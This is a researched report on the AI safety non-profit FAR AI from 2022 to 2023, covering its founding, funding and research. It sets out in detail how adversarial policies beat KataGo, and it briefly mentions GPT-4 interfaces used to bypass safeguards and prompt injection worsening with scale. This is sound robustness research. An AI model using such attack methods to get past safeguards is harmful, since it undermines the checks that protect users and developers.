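# FAR AI from its founding in July 2022 to December 2023

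## How did FAR AI begin, and what had it become by December 2023?

FAR AI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It researches AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and runs events and a shared office for others working on the problem. It launched in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) and now goes by FAR.AI.

"Alignment" in the original name means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Much of FAR AI's own research is on robustness, or how well a system performs in the worst case, including when someone is trying to make it fail. The events and the office are field building, which is work meant to bring more people into a research field and connect them.

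FAR AI's founders had noticed that many academic and independent researchers in AI safety wanted more collaborators but had no institution to recruit for them. A doctoral student with a promising idea, and even a grant, may still have no way to advertise a job, screen applicants and pay the person hired. The founders also saw that many talented people wanted to contribute to AI safety but could not find a way into the field. They hoped that one organisation could help both groups by hiring engineers to work on the projects of researchers who already had a track record.

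### Who founded it

A job advert of September 2025, *Co-working Space Manager*, says FAR AI was founded in July 2022. The organisation's current page about itself, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, lists two co-founders: Adam Gleave, the chief executive, and Karl Berzins, the president. But when the fund announced itself in July 2022, it presented four leaders, who did not include Berzins: Ethan Perez, who had recently finished a PhD at New York University; Gleave and Scott Emmons, both doctoral candidates at the University of California, Berkeley; and Claudia Shi, a doctoral candidate at Columbia.

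Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $425,800 for a "Fund for Alignment Research" under Perez. It dated this grant to October 2021, nine months before the launch. Perez planned to hire and supervise four engineers for projects on misalignment in language models, AI systems that produce text. Open Philanthropy later added $463,693 over 18 months for more research under Perez on the same subject.

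Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the same $425,800 with the same description but names the recipient as the "Language Model Safety Fund". Most likely, Perez's project first went by that name, and Open Philanthropy updated its own page after the project became part of the Fund for Alignment Research. If so, FAR AI grew partly out of a team that Perez had money to hire in 2021, and the July 2022 date mainly marks its public launch.

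The date Berzins joined FAR AI is not on record. His FAR AI profile, *Karl Berzins*, covers his earlier career, including time as acting chief operating officer of Advanced Navigation, an Australian robotics company, but does not include a starting date at FAR. Around its launch, FAR advertised for an operations manager (*Operations Manager*) to be the first member of its operations team and take over tasks that executives and other staff had split among themselves. Berzins was chief operating officer by December 2023, so he probably joined after that advert. If so, "co-founder" would refer to building the independent organisation, which did not yet exist in July 2022.

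The departures of the other three are just as hard to date. FAR AI's profile *Scott Emmons* says he co-founded the organisation and served as a research adviser. Emmons also describes himself as a co-founder in his biography, *Scott Emmons*, on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The profile *Ethan Perez* says only that Perez "previously collaborated" with FAR AI, although he was the first person on its list of leaders and held its earliest known grant. The profile *Claudia Shi* mentions no founding or leadership role. By December 2023 FAR AI was naming only Gleave and Berzins as its heads, so the other three had left the leadership within 17 months of the launch.

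The two accounts are compatible. Perez, Gleave, Emmons and Shi launched a fund, which became the organisation that Gleave and Berzins ran. The later account, on the current website, leaves out a good deal, including Perez's leadership role.

### A technical team as a service

The founders described their offering as "a technical team as a service" and compared it with an existing charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). BERI handled operations for university research groups, such as hiring a particular person a lab wanted to employ and doing the paperwork. FAR would recruit, train and manage its own engineers, then assign them to researchers' projects. It expected to work mostly with individual researchers, whereas BERI worked mostly with entire labs. It also planned to be more selective than BERI, prioritizing the research agendas its leaders found most promising if demand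 exceeded the team's time.

Researchers paid nothing at first because FAR covered the cost from its general funding. It planned to charge heavy users at cost later, and they would pay with existing grants or money FAR helped them raise.

In *Operations Manager*, FAR counted six full-time equivalent staff and four core partners, and thought it could grow at least tenfold. The four partners were Gleave, Emmons, Perez and Shi, so the service's main customers were its own leaders. Its outside clients, still on a trial basis, were the labs of Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge, and several individual researchers.

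FAR engaged its staff as contractors. It offered research engineers $50 to $100 an hour on contracts of six to twelve months, and communications specialists, who would write up and present results, $30 to $80 depending on seniority. Flexibility may have been part of the appeal, but FAR was also not yet a legal entity, and its arrangement with its fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, did not allow it to employ anyone directly. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives donations and manages finances for a project without charitable status of its own. In October 2022, FAR incorporated as a research non-profit in its own right, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*.

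The engineers' first assignments were to build reliable standard versions of algorithms that learn from human feedback, train language models on written comments about their output, and look for weaknesses in systems that outperform people at one narrow task, such as the Go program KataGo. FAR AI's researchers and their collaborators later beat KataGo.

*Tomek Korbak*, another FAR AI profile, describes Korbak's work there with Perez and Sam Bowman, a New York University professor, on aligning language models with human preferences. Korbak later moved to OpenAI. The arrangement was more or less what the founders had promised, since it gave an established researcher a collaborator and gave that collaborator a place to work in the field.

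### From service to incubator

Within about a year, the organisation was describing itself differently. *Fund for Alignment Research (FAR)*, an early entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes it as helping safety researchers "by hiring contractors". The later entry, *FAR AI*, calls it a research incubator and accelerator. At first, FAR supplied staff for research agendas brought by its partners. It later chose the agendas itself, explored several at a small scale with its own researchers, and put more people on those that showed promise.

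The exact date of this change is unclear. The earliest dated evidence is a grant from December 2022. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* says the grant supports an organisation that works "to incubate and accelerate research agendas", which would put the change within five months of the launch. But the identical phrase appears in the entry for a 2024 grant, so it could be stock text added later. The change was certainly complete by 9 October 2023, when Soroush Pour, in *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave (CEO, FAR AI)*, introduced FAR AI to podcast listeners as a home for research "too resource-intensive for academia but not ready for commercialisation".

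In its end-of-year review, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), FAR AI described the idea a little differently, saying it looked for agendas that were too large for individual academics or independent researchers and "not aligned with the interests of for-profit organizations". Work that is "not ready for commercialisation" might become profitable one day, and a company could then take it over, but work that runs against companies' interests, such as publishing the flaws in their products, would need a charity permanently. FAR AI's portfolio could include both kinds of work.

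The change was also smaller than the labels suggest. Under the first model, FAR's staff already worked mainly on its own leaders' agendas, and those leaders had reserved the right to choose among the others. The main thing FAR dropped was the plan to take on many more outside partners, and part of that plan survived. FAR continued its original service for Perez, its first leader, after he had stopped leading. Open Philanthropy gave FAR AI $645,750 for the expenses of independent researchers whom Perez would mentor, and another $2.4 million for the same purpose in 2024.

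Gleave seems to have still thought that the wider service was worth providing. Pour's notes on the interview list several ideas for useful projects that Gleave mentioned, including an "agency model to support AI safety researchers", which sounds very similar to FAR in July 2022.

### Research and general-support money

FAR AI's funding moved from grants for one person's projects toward general support, which a charity may spend as it sees fit and which suits an incubator better. Open Philanthropy granted it $625,000 in December 2022. Good Ventures records a further $460,000 in general support, most likely from July 2023, since its entry for the next such grant, *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*, refers back to support in that month. The 2024 grant was for $2.16 million over three years. Project funding also continued, including $50,000 from Open Philanthropy for interpretability, the study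 of what goes on inside AI models, in collaboration with the researcher Alex Tamkin.

In the first half of 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $2,028,000 for FAR AI's general support, more than any of Open Philanthropy's grants to it in 2022 and 2023. The money in that round came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), six recommenders each estimated how much good additional money would do for every applicant, and the organisers used those estimates to simulate many ways of dividing the funds. FAR AI therefore had a second major backer, independent of Open Philanthropy, within a year of its launch.

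### The December 2023 review

*What's New at FAR.AI* is the fullest account of the organisation at the end of this period. It also appeals for staff, collaborators and donations, and it contains inconsistencies. The page is dated 1 December 2023 but describes a workshop held that December in the past tense, so somebody must have written that part before the event or revised it later. FAR AI also claimed more than 160 participants across its events in one place and around 150 in another.

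The review divides FAR AI's work into three pillars. The first, research, covered the science of robustness, "value alignment" (better ways for people to convey what they want to an AI system) and model evaluation (testing systems for properties that matter to safety). FAR AI contrasted this range of research with other safety labs that bet on a single direction. The second pillar was FAR Labs, a coworking space in Berkeley with about 40 members. The third was field building, mainly workshops for machine learning researchers and a meeting of senior scientists from several countries.

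FAR AI reported 12 full-time staff in the introduction and 11.5 full-time equivalents further down. The breakdown adds up to the lower figure: Gleave and Berzins, five technical staff, three people in operations, and one and a half in communications. That is nearly double the six it had in July 2022. Fewer than half of the staff were in technical posts, which fits an organisation that also had an office and events to run, but five is a small number for a "portfolio" of research.

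By December 2023, FAR AI counted 13 academic papers since its founding and said some had been published at ICML and EMNLP, leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Its team of five would have struggled to produce that many in 17 months alone, but collaborators elsewhere and researchers such as Korbak, who worked with Perez, account for part of the total. FAR AI had also built its own computing cluster, codenamed "flamingo", which it shared with partner organisations.

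FAR's hiring plans reflected the change in its model. In 2022 it wanted engineers to carry out its partners' ideas. By December 2023 it was "particularly eager" to find senior research engineers, or research scientists who would bring their own new agenda. It hoped to add up to five technical staff over the next 12 months, and said it would be comfortable adding one or two with the funding it had secured.

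That looks cautious given the tax filings. Siviq, a website that republishes American charities' tax returns, has FAR AI's 2024 return, and its year-on-year changes imply revenue of about $8.1 million and expenses of about $2.8 million in 2023. Lucidodata, a similar site, has the same revenue figure. FAR AI finished 2023 with net assets of $6.8 million, of which $5.3 million was unrestricted, enough for almost two more years at the 2023 rate of spending. Some of the money may have arrived after FAR AI wrote the review, and the reserves had to pay for the office and events as well as the research. Still, FAR AI probably said "one or two" because it wanted several years of salary in hand before making an offer, not because it was short of cash.

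FAR AI still grew, and by September 2025 it had more than 30 staff and had produced over 40 papers. In January 2026 it announced the past year's funding commitments and a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

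## How did its researchers beat a superhuman Go program, and what did that show?

KataGo plays Go better than any human. Within a year of FAR's launch, its engineers and their collaborators had built an opponent that beat KataGo almost every time, although a novice could beat that opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) reported the first attack that November in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Tony Wang was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the rest of the team came mostly from FAR AI and Berkeley. By the time the team presented the final version at the ICML conference in 2023, they had a much better attack and had changed "Professional-Level" in the title to "Superhuman".

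### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the group and takes it off the board. Empty points surrounded by one colour are that player's territory. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row.

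David Wu published KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The network alone plays about as well as a weak professional. KataGo normally adds a tree search, which tries out promising moves, the likely replies, and so on, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The number of visits is how many positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits.

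KataGo learned through self-play, playing tens of millions of games against itself and training its network on the results. Self-play seems likely to make a program hard to exploit, since a player that keeps meeting its own weaknesses has a chance to fix them. Mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training only approximates them. In 2020 Gleave and other colleagues had trained adversarial policies, players that learn only to beat one particular opponent, against simulated robots that had learned by self-play. The adversarial policies won, but the robots were well below human level, so perhaps they lost because they were not very good. KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public, so a lack of skill would less easily explain a weakness in it.

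### Training an opponent for one victim

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The team could feed any position into the network of the victim (the program under attack) and read its output, but could not see the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has roughly this much access. The victim's weights also stayed fixed, so it could not learn from its losses.

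The adversary started with a random network and played repeatedly against KataGo. It trained only on its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. It chose moves with a tree search much like KataGo's, but predicted its opponent's replies differently. In self-play, a program predicts these replies with its own network, because its opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary used KataGo's network instead, so its search could find moves that would be terrible against a sensible opponent but that KataGo would answer badly.

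The prediction was accurate only for a victim that played without search. The team also tried running the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree, but this was too slow against a victim with many visits.

An adversary that starts by playing randomly almost always loses to an expert, which gives it little to learn from. The team therefore used a curriculum of KataGo snapshots, which KataGo's developers had published from throughout its training. The adversary began against an early snapshot and moved to a stronger one each time it was winning more than half its games.

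### The pass attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took about 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary secured a small corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered a few stones there that KataGo could easily have captured. KataGo then passed without capturing them, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game.

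The computer scored these games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which stones still on the board count as alive and an empty area belongs to a player only if no enemy stones border it. The adversary therefore got points for its corner, while KataGo got none for the much larger area with the stray stones in it. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of about 134 points, but one move later it lost by 86.

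Many Go players thought this was a cheat. At the end of a game, players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and by that standard KataGo had won easily. Some critics added that KataGo is meant to help human players, who would not want it to end every game by capturing obviously dead stones.

Wang replied that KataGo had trained on the rules used in the attack. It trained under many sets of rules, most commonly versions of Tromp-Taylor, and the network received the current set as an input. The rules were modified slightly so that players did not have to capture stones inside completely secure territory, but KataGo's territory in these games was not secure in that sense. The team had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass earlier for the convenience of human opponents. With enough search, KataGo evaluated passing as a losing move. Wang concluded that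 the attack exposed a real mistake in the network.

That answers the complaint about the rules, but the critics also pointed out that hardly anyone uses KataGo with so little search. The first version of the paper reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo at 64 visits. Wu could reproduce the mistake in the bare network but found that even a tiny search fixed it. In the final version, the same kind of adversary won only 15.3% of games when KataGo had eight visits, which is much closer to Wu's finding. The pass attack exposed a real flaw in KataGo's network, but the complete program's search already largely corrected it.

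### The cyclic attack

Wang had said the team was working on attacks that did not depend on the scoring rules. For these, the team changed KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The pass attack lost every game against this version.

The patch created a new weakness, because it sometimes forced KataGo to move in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones. One trial adversary learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one, so it was exploiting only a flaw in the patch.

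Another adversary exploits a much more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It was trained in 28 stages, starting against an early KataGo without search and ending against the strongest network at 131,072 visits. The training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, roughly a hundred times as much as the pass attack.

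Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analyzes one such game in *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website. KataGo played black with 1,600 visits. By move 9 the adversary had played so poorly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human player would also have judged black to be well ahead. At move 20 the adversary started a small group that looked dead in one quarter of the board, and KataGo built around it. From move 74 the adversary used that group to help encircle the black stones around it, which were by then joining into a ring.

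The encirclement took more than a hundred moves. KataGo could have saved the ring at almost any point with moves that Pelrine thought a player with only a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, and at move 189 the adversary closed the last way out. The game went on for another 109 moves and the adversary won by 83.5 points, a result that didn't depend on how dead stones were counted.

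The same attack worked against ordinary KataGo, so the adversary was not exploiting the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Patch against careless passing | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | On | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| 4,096 | Off | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| 1 million | Off | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| 10 million | Off | 36 of 50 (72%) |

At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits. Each position was the last from which it could still have won, and it failed in all five.

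Search did help, though. In a different set of ten decisive positions, from games against an earlier version of the adversary, KataGo played wrongly at 1,600 visits but found a winning move in eight at 500,000. During training, the adversary partly offset this by learning to close its traps earlier, so KataGo had to search more moves ahead to see the capture.

### Other programs and human players

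The team also tried the adversary on two other superhuman programs, with no further training. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict their replies.

Pelrine then learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, another page on the project's website, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, an online Go server. In the other game, the capture worked but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a top human player to beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each at 100,000 visits. Other players later used the attack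 against several programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public.

The adversary is bad at Go. Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and when the team let the public play it on KGS for a month, it ranked at about the level of a beginner. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary, which makes sense only if the adversary exploits a particular weakness in KataGo's play. If the team had instead found a more efficient way to train a very strong Go player, the adversary should have beaten Wang easily. A small reservation is that the adversary was predicting Wang's moves with KataGo's network, which cannot have helped it.

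### Attempts to repair KataGo

Wu responded quickly with a mild form of adversarial training, in which a system practises against the attacks that beat it. From mid-December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, many of which Wu had prepared by hand. By May 2023 the original adversary was nearly harmless, and it won none of 50 games against the newest large network, even with the network limited to 32 visits per move.

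The team then gave the adversary about 50% more training, this time against the improved KataGo. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings. Attacks now needed more training, and Wang and colleagues thought that giving KataGo much more of the same defensive training might eventually make them impractical.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that hope along with two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The paper came from FAR AI and several members of the original team, and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

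They first attacked Wu's own defence, which had been running for another year. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of its games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023, at 4,096 visits. Wu then added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, at 65,536 visits. The researchers also found a "gift attack" that did not need a ring. KataGo gave away two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

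For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. This is progress against attacks that use little computing power, although a human would hardly notice the differences between the rings that KataGo had learned to handle and the ones that still beat it.

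### Why rings?

The third defence also tested an explanation for KataGo's weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network learns a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. A ring might be especially difficult because information passed along it returns to where it started.

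There is good evidence that the ring shape itself causes KataGo's errors. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in several positions by changing the colour of one or two stones, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically even though they chose changes that made almost no difference to the actual game.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution caused the weakness by training a Go program on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games, even at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

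So a Go program can have this weakness without convolution. Wu had said that a transformer might or might not have it. Convolution may still make the weakness worse, but Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely shared cause. Large rings are very rare in normal games, and a program that plays only itself has an opponent that misjudges them too, so it never exploits the mistake.

KataGo has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they give significantly stronger analysis, with fewer misreads in complicated fights. KataGo's weakness to cyclic attacks lasted at least until May 2024, about 17 months after Wu began training against it, and whether the new networks share it is an open question. The vision transformer's losses suggest that a new architecture would not be enough to fix it,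 but KataGo's transformers are much stronger programs, and Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

### What carries over from Go

Rings of stones matter only in Go, so any wider lesson has to be about how such flaws arise and how hard they are to remove. One specialist in multi-agent systems objected that there was no new lesson, because textbooks already explain that simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The team answered that most machine learning experts it had consulted beforehand expected the attack to fail. Both points can be true, because the theory allowed for such a weakness but could not predict how large it would be in a program this strong, or that a person could learn to exploit it.

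Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because the programs are far better than humans, an attacker has only a limited choice of moves, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. If robustness is this hard in Go, they expect it to be harder in the open-ended settings where people use other AI systems.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because self-play may have caused the problem. Language models learn mostly from human-written text, and there is no particular reason to expect them to share a blind spot that comes from playing only against oneself. Wang and colleagues accepted that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Their attacker also benefited from about a million practice games against an opponent that never changed. A company that runs an AI system on its own servers could notice someone probing it on that scale, and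 could update the system in the meantime.

But once the team had found the attack on a public program, Pelrine and later players could use it on others, including one whose code they had never seen, without needing a million games against each. Any AI systems that share a weakness could be open to the same approach, whatever caused the weakness. Ordinary use may also fail to reveal such flaws. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo for about three years, and as far as the team knew, no one had exploited this one.

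The results on defence are less discouraging than they look from the win rates alone. Stopping a known attack took little computing power, and in the nine-round arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and that the main obstacle is finding enough different attacks.

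## What else did its research find?

The attacks on KataGo were one of FAR AI's many projects. *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), published that November, describes the others under the three headings also used in FAR AI's end-of-year review: the science of robustness, value alignment and model evaluation. The robustness research aimed to predict how easily systems will fail under attack as they grow, and what it would take to prevent that. Model evaluation included both interpretability and tests of a model's behaviour alone.

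FAR AI pursued several research directions because it thought the methods already in use could not guarantee safety. The main one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. More promising approaches existed but were at a very early stage. FAR AI seems to have roughly kept to its plan of trying several and expanding the best. Most of the later entries in its list *All Publications* are about robustness and interpretability, while training models on written comments, one of its first directions, does not appear after 2023.

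Apart from its work on Go, FAR AI's robustness research was mostly still a plan in November 2023. It wanted to find scaling laws for robustness in language models, and in July 2024 it reported that adversarial training made models much more robust but that increasing their size alone did not. In December 2023, its researchers tested new developer interfaces for OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that they could be used to bypass the model's safeguards.

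### Learning from written comments

In RLHF, a person usually picks the better of two outputs. That choice doesn't show what was wrong with the other output, but a short written comment can. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tried to train a model on such comments.

First, InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, summarised posts from the website Reddit. The researchers wrote a comment on each summary's faults, and InstructGPT used the comment to write 20 revised summaries. A separate program picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment, since comments often described what a good summary would contain. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions, training it further to produce similar summaries without a comment.

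The method used only 100 comments, whereas an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), had collected more than 64,000 comparisons. That contrast overstates how little human feedback the method needed, because InstructGPT had already learned from human feedback before it wrote the revisions. Human evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 35% for InstructGPT's own summaries and 44% for a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The evaluation covered only 100 posts, so the lead over the 44% model could partly be luck.

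The same group reported a larger study in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2023). They paid annotators to comment on 5,000 summaries and to write better reference summaries. Evaluators preferred these to the Reddit users' own summaries 72% of the time. Compared with the annotators' summaries, those from the model trained on revisions won 31.3% of the time, those from a model trained directly on the annotators' summaries won 28.9%, and those from the model that wrote the first drafts won 22.5%. To combine written feedback with comparisons, the researchers had the model trained on revisions write 64 summaries of each post, then used a second model trained on comparisons to pick the best. This raised the win rate to 50.8%, about level with the annotators.

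The 100-comment result did not replicate. With that few comments, the fine-tuned model did worse than the model that had written the drafts. Scheurer and colleagues suspected this was because they had written the first set of comments themselves, while the paid annotators' comments were more varied. Picking the revision most similar to the comment now worked no better than picking at random, so they had a language model judge which revision followed the comment best.

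The comments helped, but much of the improvement came from asking the model for a second draft. When the researchers told it to improve a summary without a comment, evaluators preferred the new version 59.4% of the time. This rose to 63.9% with a comment, and to 69.1% with a comment and the better selection method.

FAR AI was still citing the 100-sample result in *2023 Alignment Research Updates*, eight months after the larger study. It also reported that the method was especially useful for writing code. A team led by Juan Rocamonde applied the idea to robots, using CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to reward a robot when the images matched a written description.

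According to Scheurer and colleagues, the AI company Anthropic used the same procedure in its Constitutional AI method but had a language model write the comments. This removed the cost of paying people to write them. A journal version of the language-feedback work followed in 2024, and *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) cites it alongside many newer ways of training with written feedback.

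### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Language models generally improve as developers make them larger and train them on more text. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) looked for tasks on which models get worse instead. A language model learns to predict text, which is not quite the same as doing what a user asks, so a model that predicts better could do worse on some tasks. Any such problem would grow as AI advanced.

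They searched by holding a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, with results on GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organisers then tried the task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk of GPT-3. For the winning tasks, they also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, to check that the answers labelled correct were correct.

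The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize of $20,000 or the grand prize of $100,000, largely because no entry showed convincingly that the failure it demonstrated would have serious real-world consequences.

In one winner, Memo Trap, a model must finish a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". The right answer is "heavy", but a model that has learned the proverb well tends to write "fonder". In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as the models got larger. GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model and worse than random guessing.

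McKenzie and colleagues thought that memorised text was overriding the instructions in four of the winning tasks, including this one. In another four, they thought models were solving an easier task that resembled the real one. They attributed the results on two more to misleading examples in the prompt, and those on the last to models imitating a reasoning mistake that people often make.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered, and on the last it improved throughout.

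Wei and colleagues suggested that performance declines when an easier task distracts the model from the real one. Suppose a model is asked whether a beagle is *not* a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. A small model answers at random. A medium-sized one associates beagles with dogs and answers "dog", so it does worse than chance, and a large enough one takes the "not" into account. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they found that a single worked example in the prompt stopped the decline on the four remaining tasks.

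Models that recovered were not always good at the task. On Memo Trap and two other tasks that Wei and colleagues counted as recovering, the largest PaLM was still less accurate than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues found the reverse pattern on a task about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model is only supposed to process. Models first improved with size, then got worse as they became better at following instructions, including the hidden ones. Neither improvement nor decline among small models was therefore a good guide to how larger ones would perform.

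FAR AI took the contest as fairly good news because it had turned up only a limited number of cases. Researchers were still finding new ones in 2026. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models forecast better when scored on yes-or-no predictions but worse when scored on the whole range of possible outcomes, and that the problem persisted in the most advanced models tested. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse on 115 questions in standard benchmarks, which made up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. Choosing questions because larger models fail them probably exaggerates the effect, and the model families named in the paper are open ones with at most 405 billion parameters.

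### Firm answers to moral dilemmas

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 language models a survey of 1,367 moral choices. In 687 of them, one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of driving on. The other 680 were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. The researchers used language models to write most of the scenarios. Paid annotators confirmed that the clear scenarios had one better action.

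A model's answer can depend on how a question is phrased or which option comes first. The researchers therefore wrote each choice in six forms, using three wordings and both orders of the two actions. They put each form to the model five or ten times, then averaged how often it picked each action across the forms. A model that picks each action half the time is as uncertain as it can be. The researchers could also tell whether a model was undecided under every wording or gave firm answers that changed with the wording.

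Most models gave the common-sense answer to the clear questions and were uncertain about the ambiguous ones. Some of the smallest models were uncertain even about the clear ones, in several cases because their answers changed with the wording. Some models also failed oddly on questions involving sport and games. For example, at least seven strongly favoured faking a foul in basketball to gain a free throw.

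Seven models gave fairly firm answers to the ambiguous questions too, with an average split of about 80 to 20 between the two actions. Four of them (GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2) largely agreed with each other. All four strongly favoured refusing to help the parent die, and they also favoured continuing a revolution that would cost lives but could free many people.

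Scherrer and colleagues suggested that training on human preferences had given these models opinions that carried over to questions without an accepted answer. They did not test this, and one of the seven firm models, Google's Flan-T5-XL, is an open model that had no such training. Some of the firmness may also come from the survey. Several commercial models at first declined to answer a few of the questions, so the researchers instructed them not to refuse. Only the researchers reviewed the ambiguous scenarios, and some of these may have had a better answer.

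In its summary, FAR AI emphasised that these preferences "vary between models". They do across the full set of 28, but the agreement among the leading companies' models may matter more. If millions of people get the same firm answer to a disputed question from different chatbots, they won't get a second opinion by switching.

Later researchers extended the survey approach to other dilemmas and languages. *Right vs. Right* (2024) tests which value models put first when two conflict. In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024), researchers wrote 472 scenarios in Chinese and found that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini tended to give firm, individualist answers, while two Chinese models, Ernie and ChatGLM, tended to give less definite, collectivist ones. The agreement that Scherrer and colleagues found may therefore have been limited to American companies' models.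 *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, warns that such survey results do not necessarily mean that models have stable moral beliefs, and cites the inconsistencies in the 2023 survey as part of the evidence.

### Reading a model's guess at each layer

FAR AI's interpretability work included a way to follow a language model's prediction as it forms. The model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next word. In 2020 a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies that final conversion to the hidden states of earlier layers to show what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

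It worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. On one of them, GPT-Neo, it produced nothing sensible before layer 21, and on others it often returned the last word the model had read. One reason is that layers can represent information differently, so a conversion made for the last layer can give wrong results on an earlier one.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a translation step. If $h$ is the hidden state at some layer and $W_U$ is the model's final conversion, the two methods are:

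$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{LayerNorm}[h]\,W_U$$

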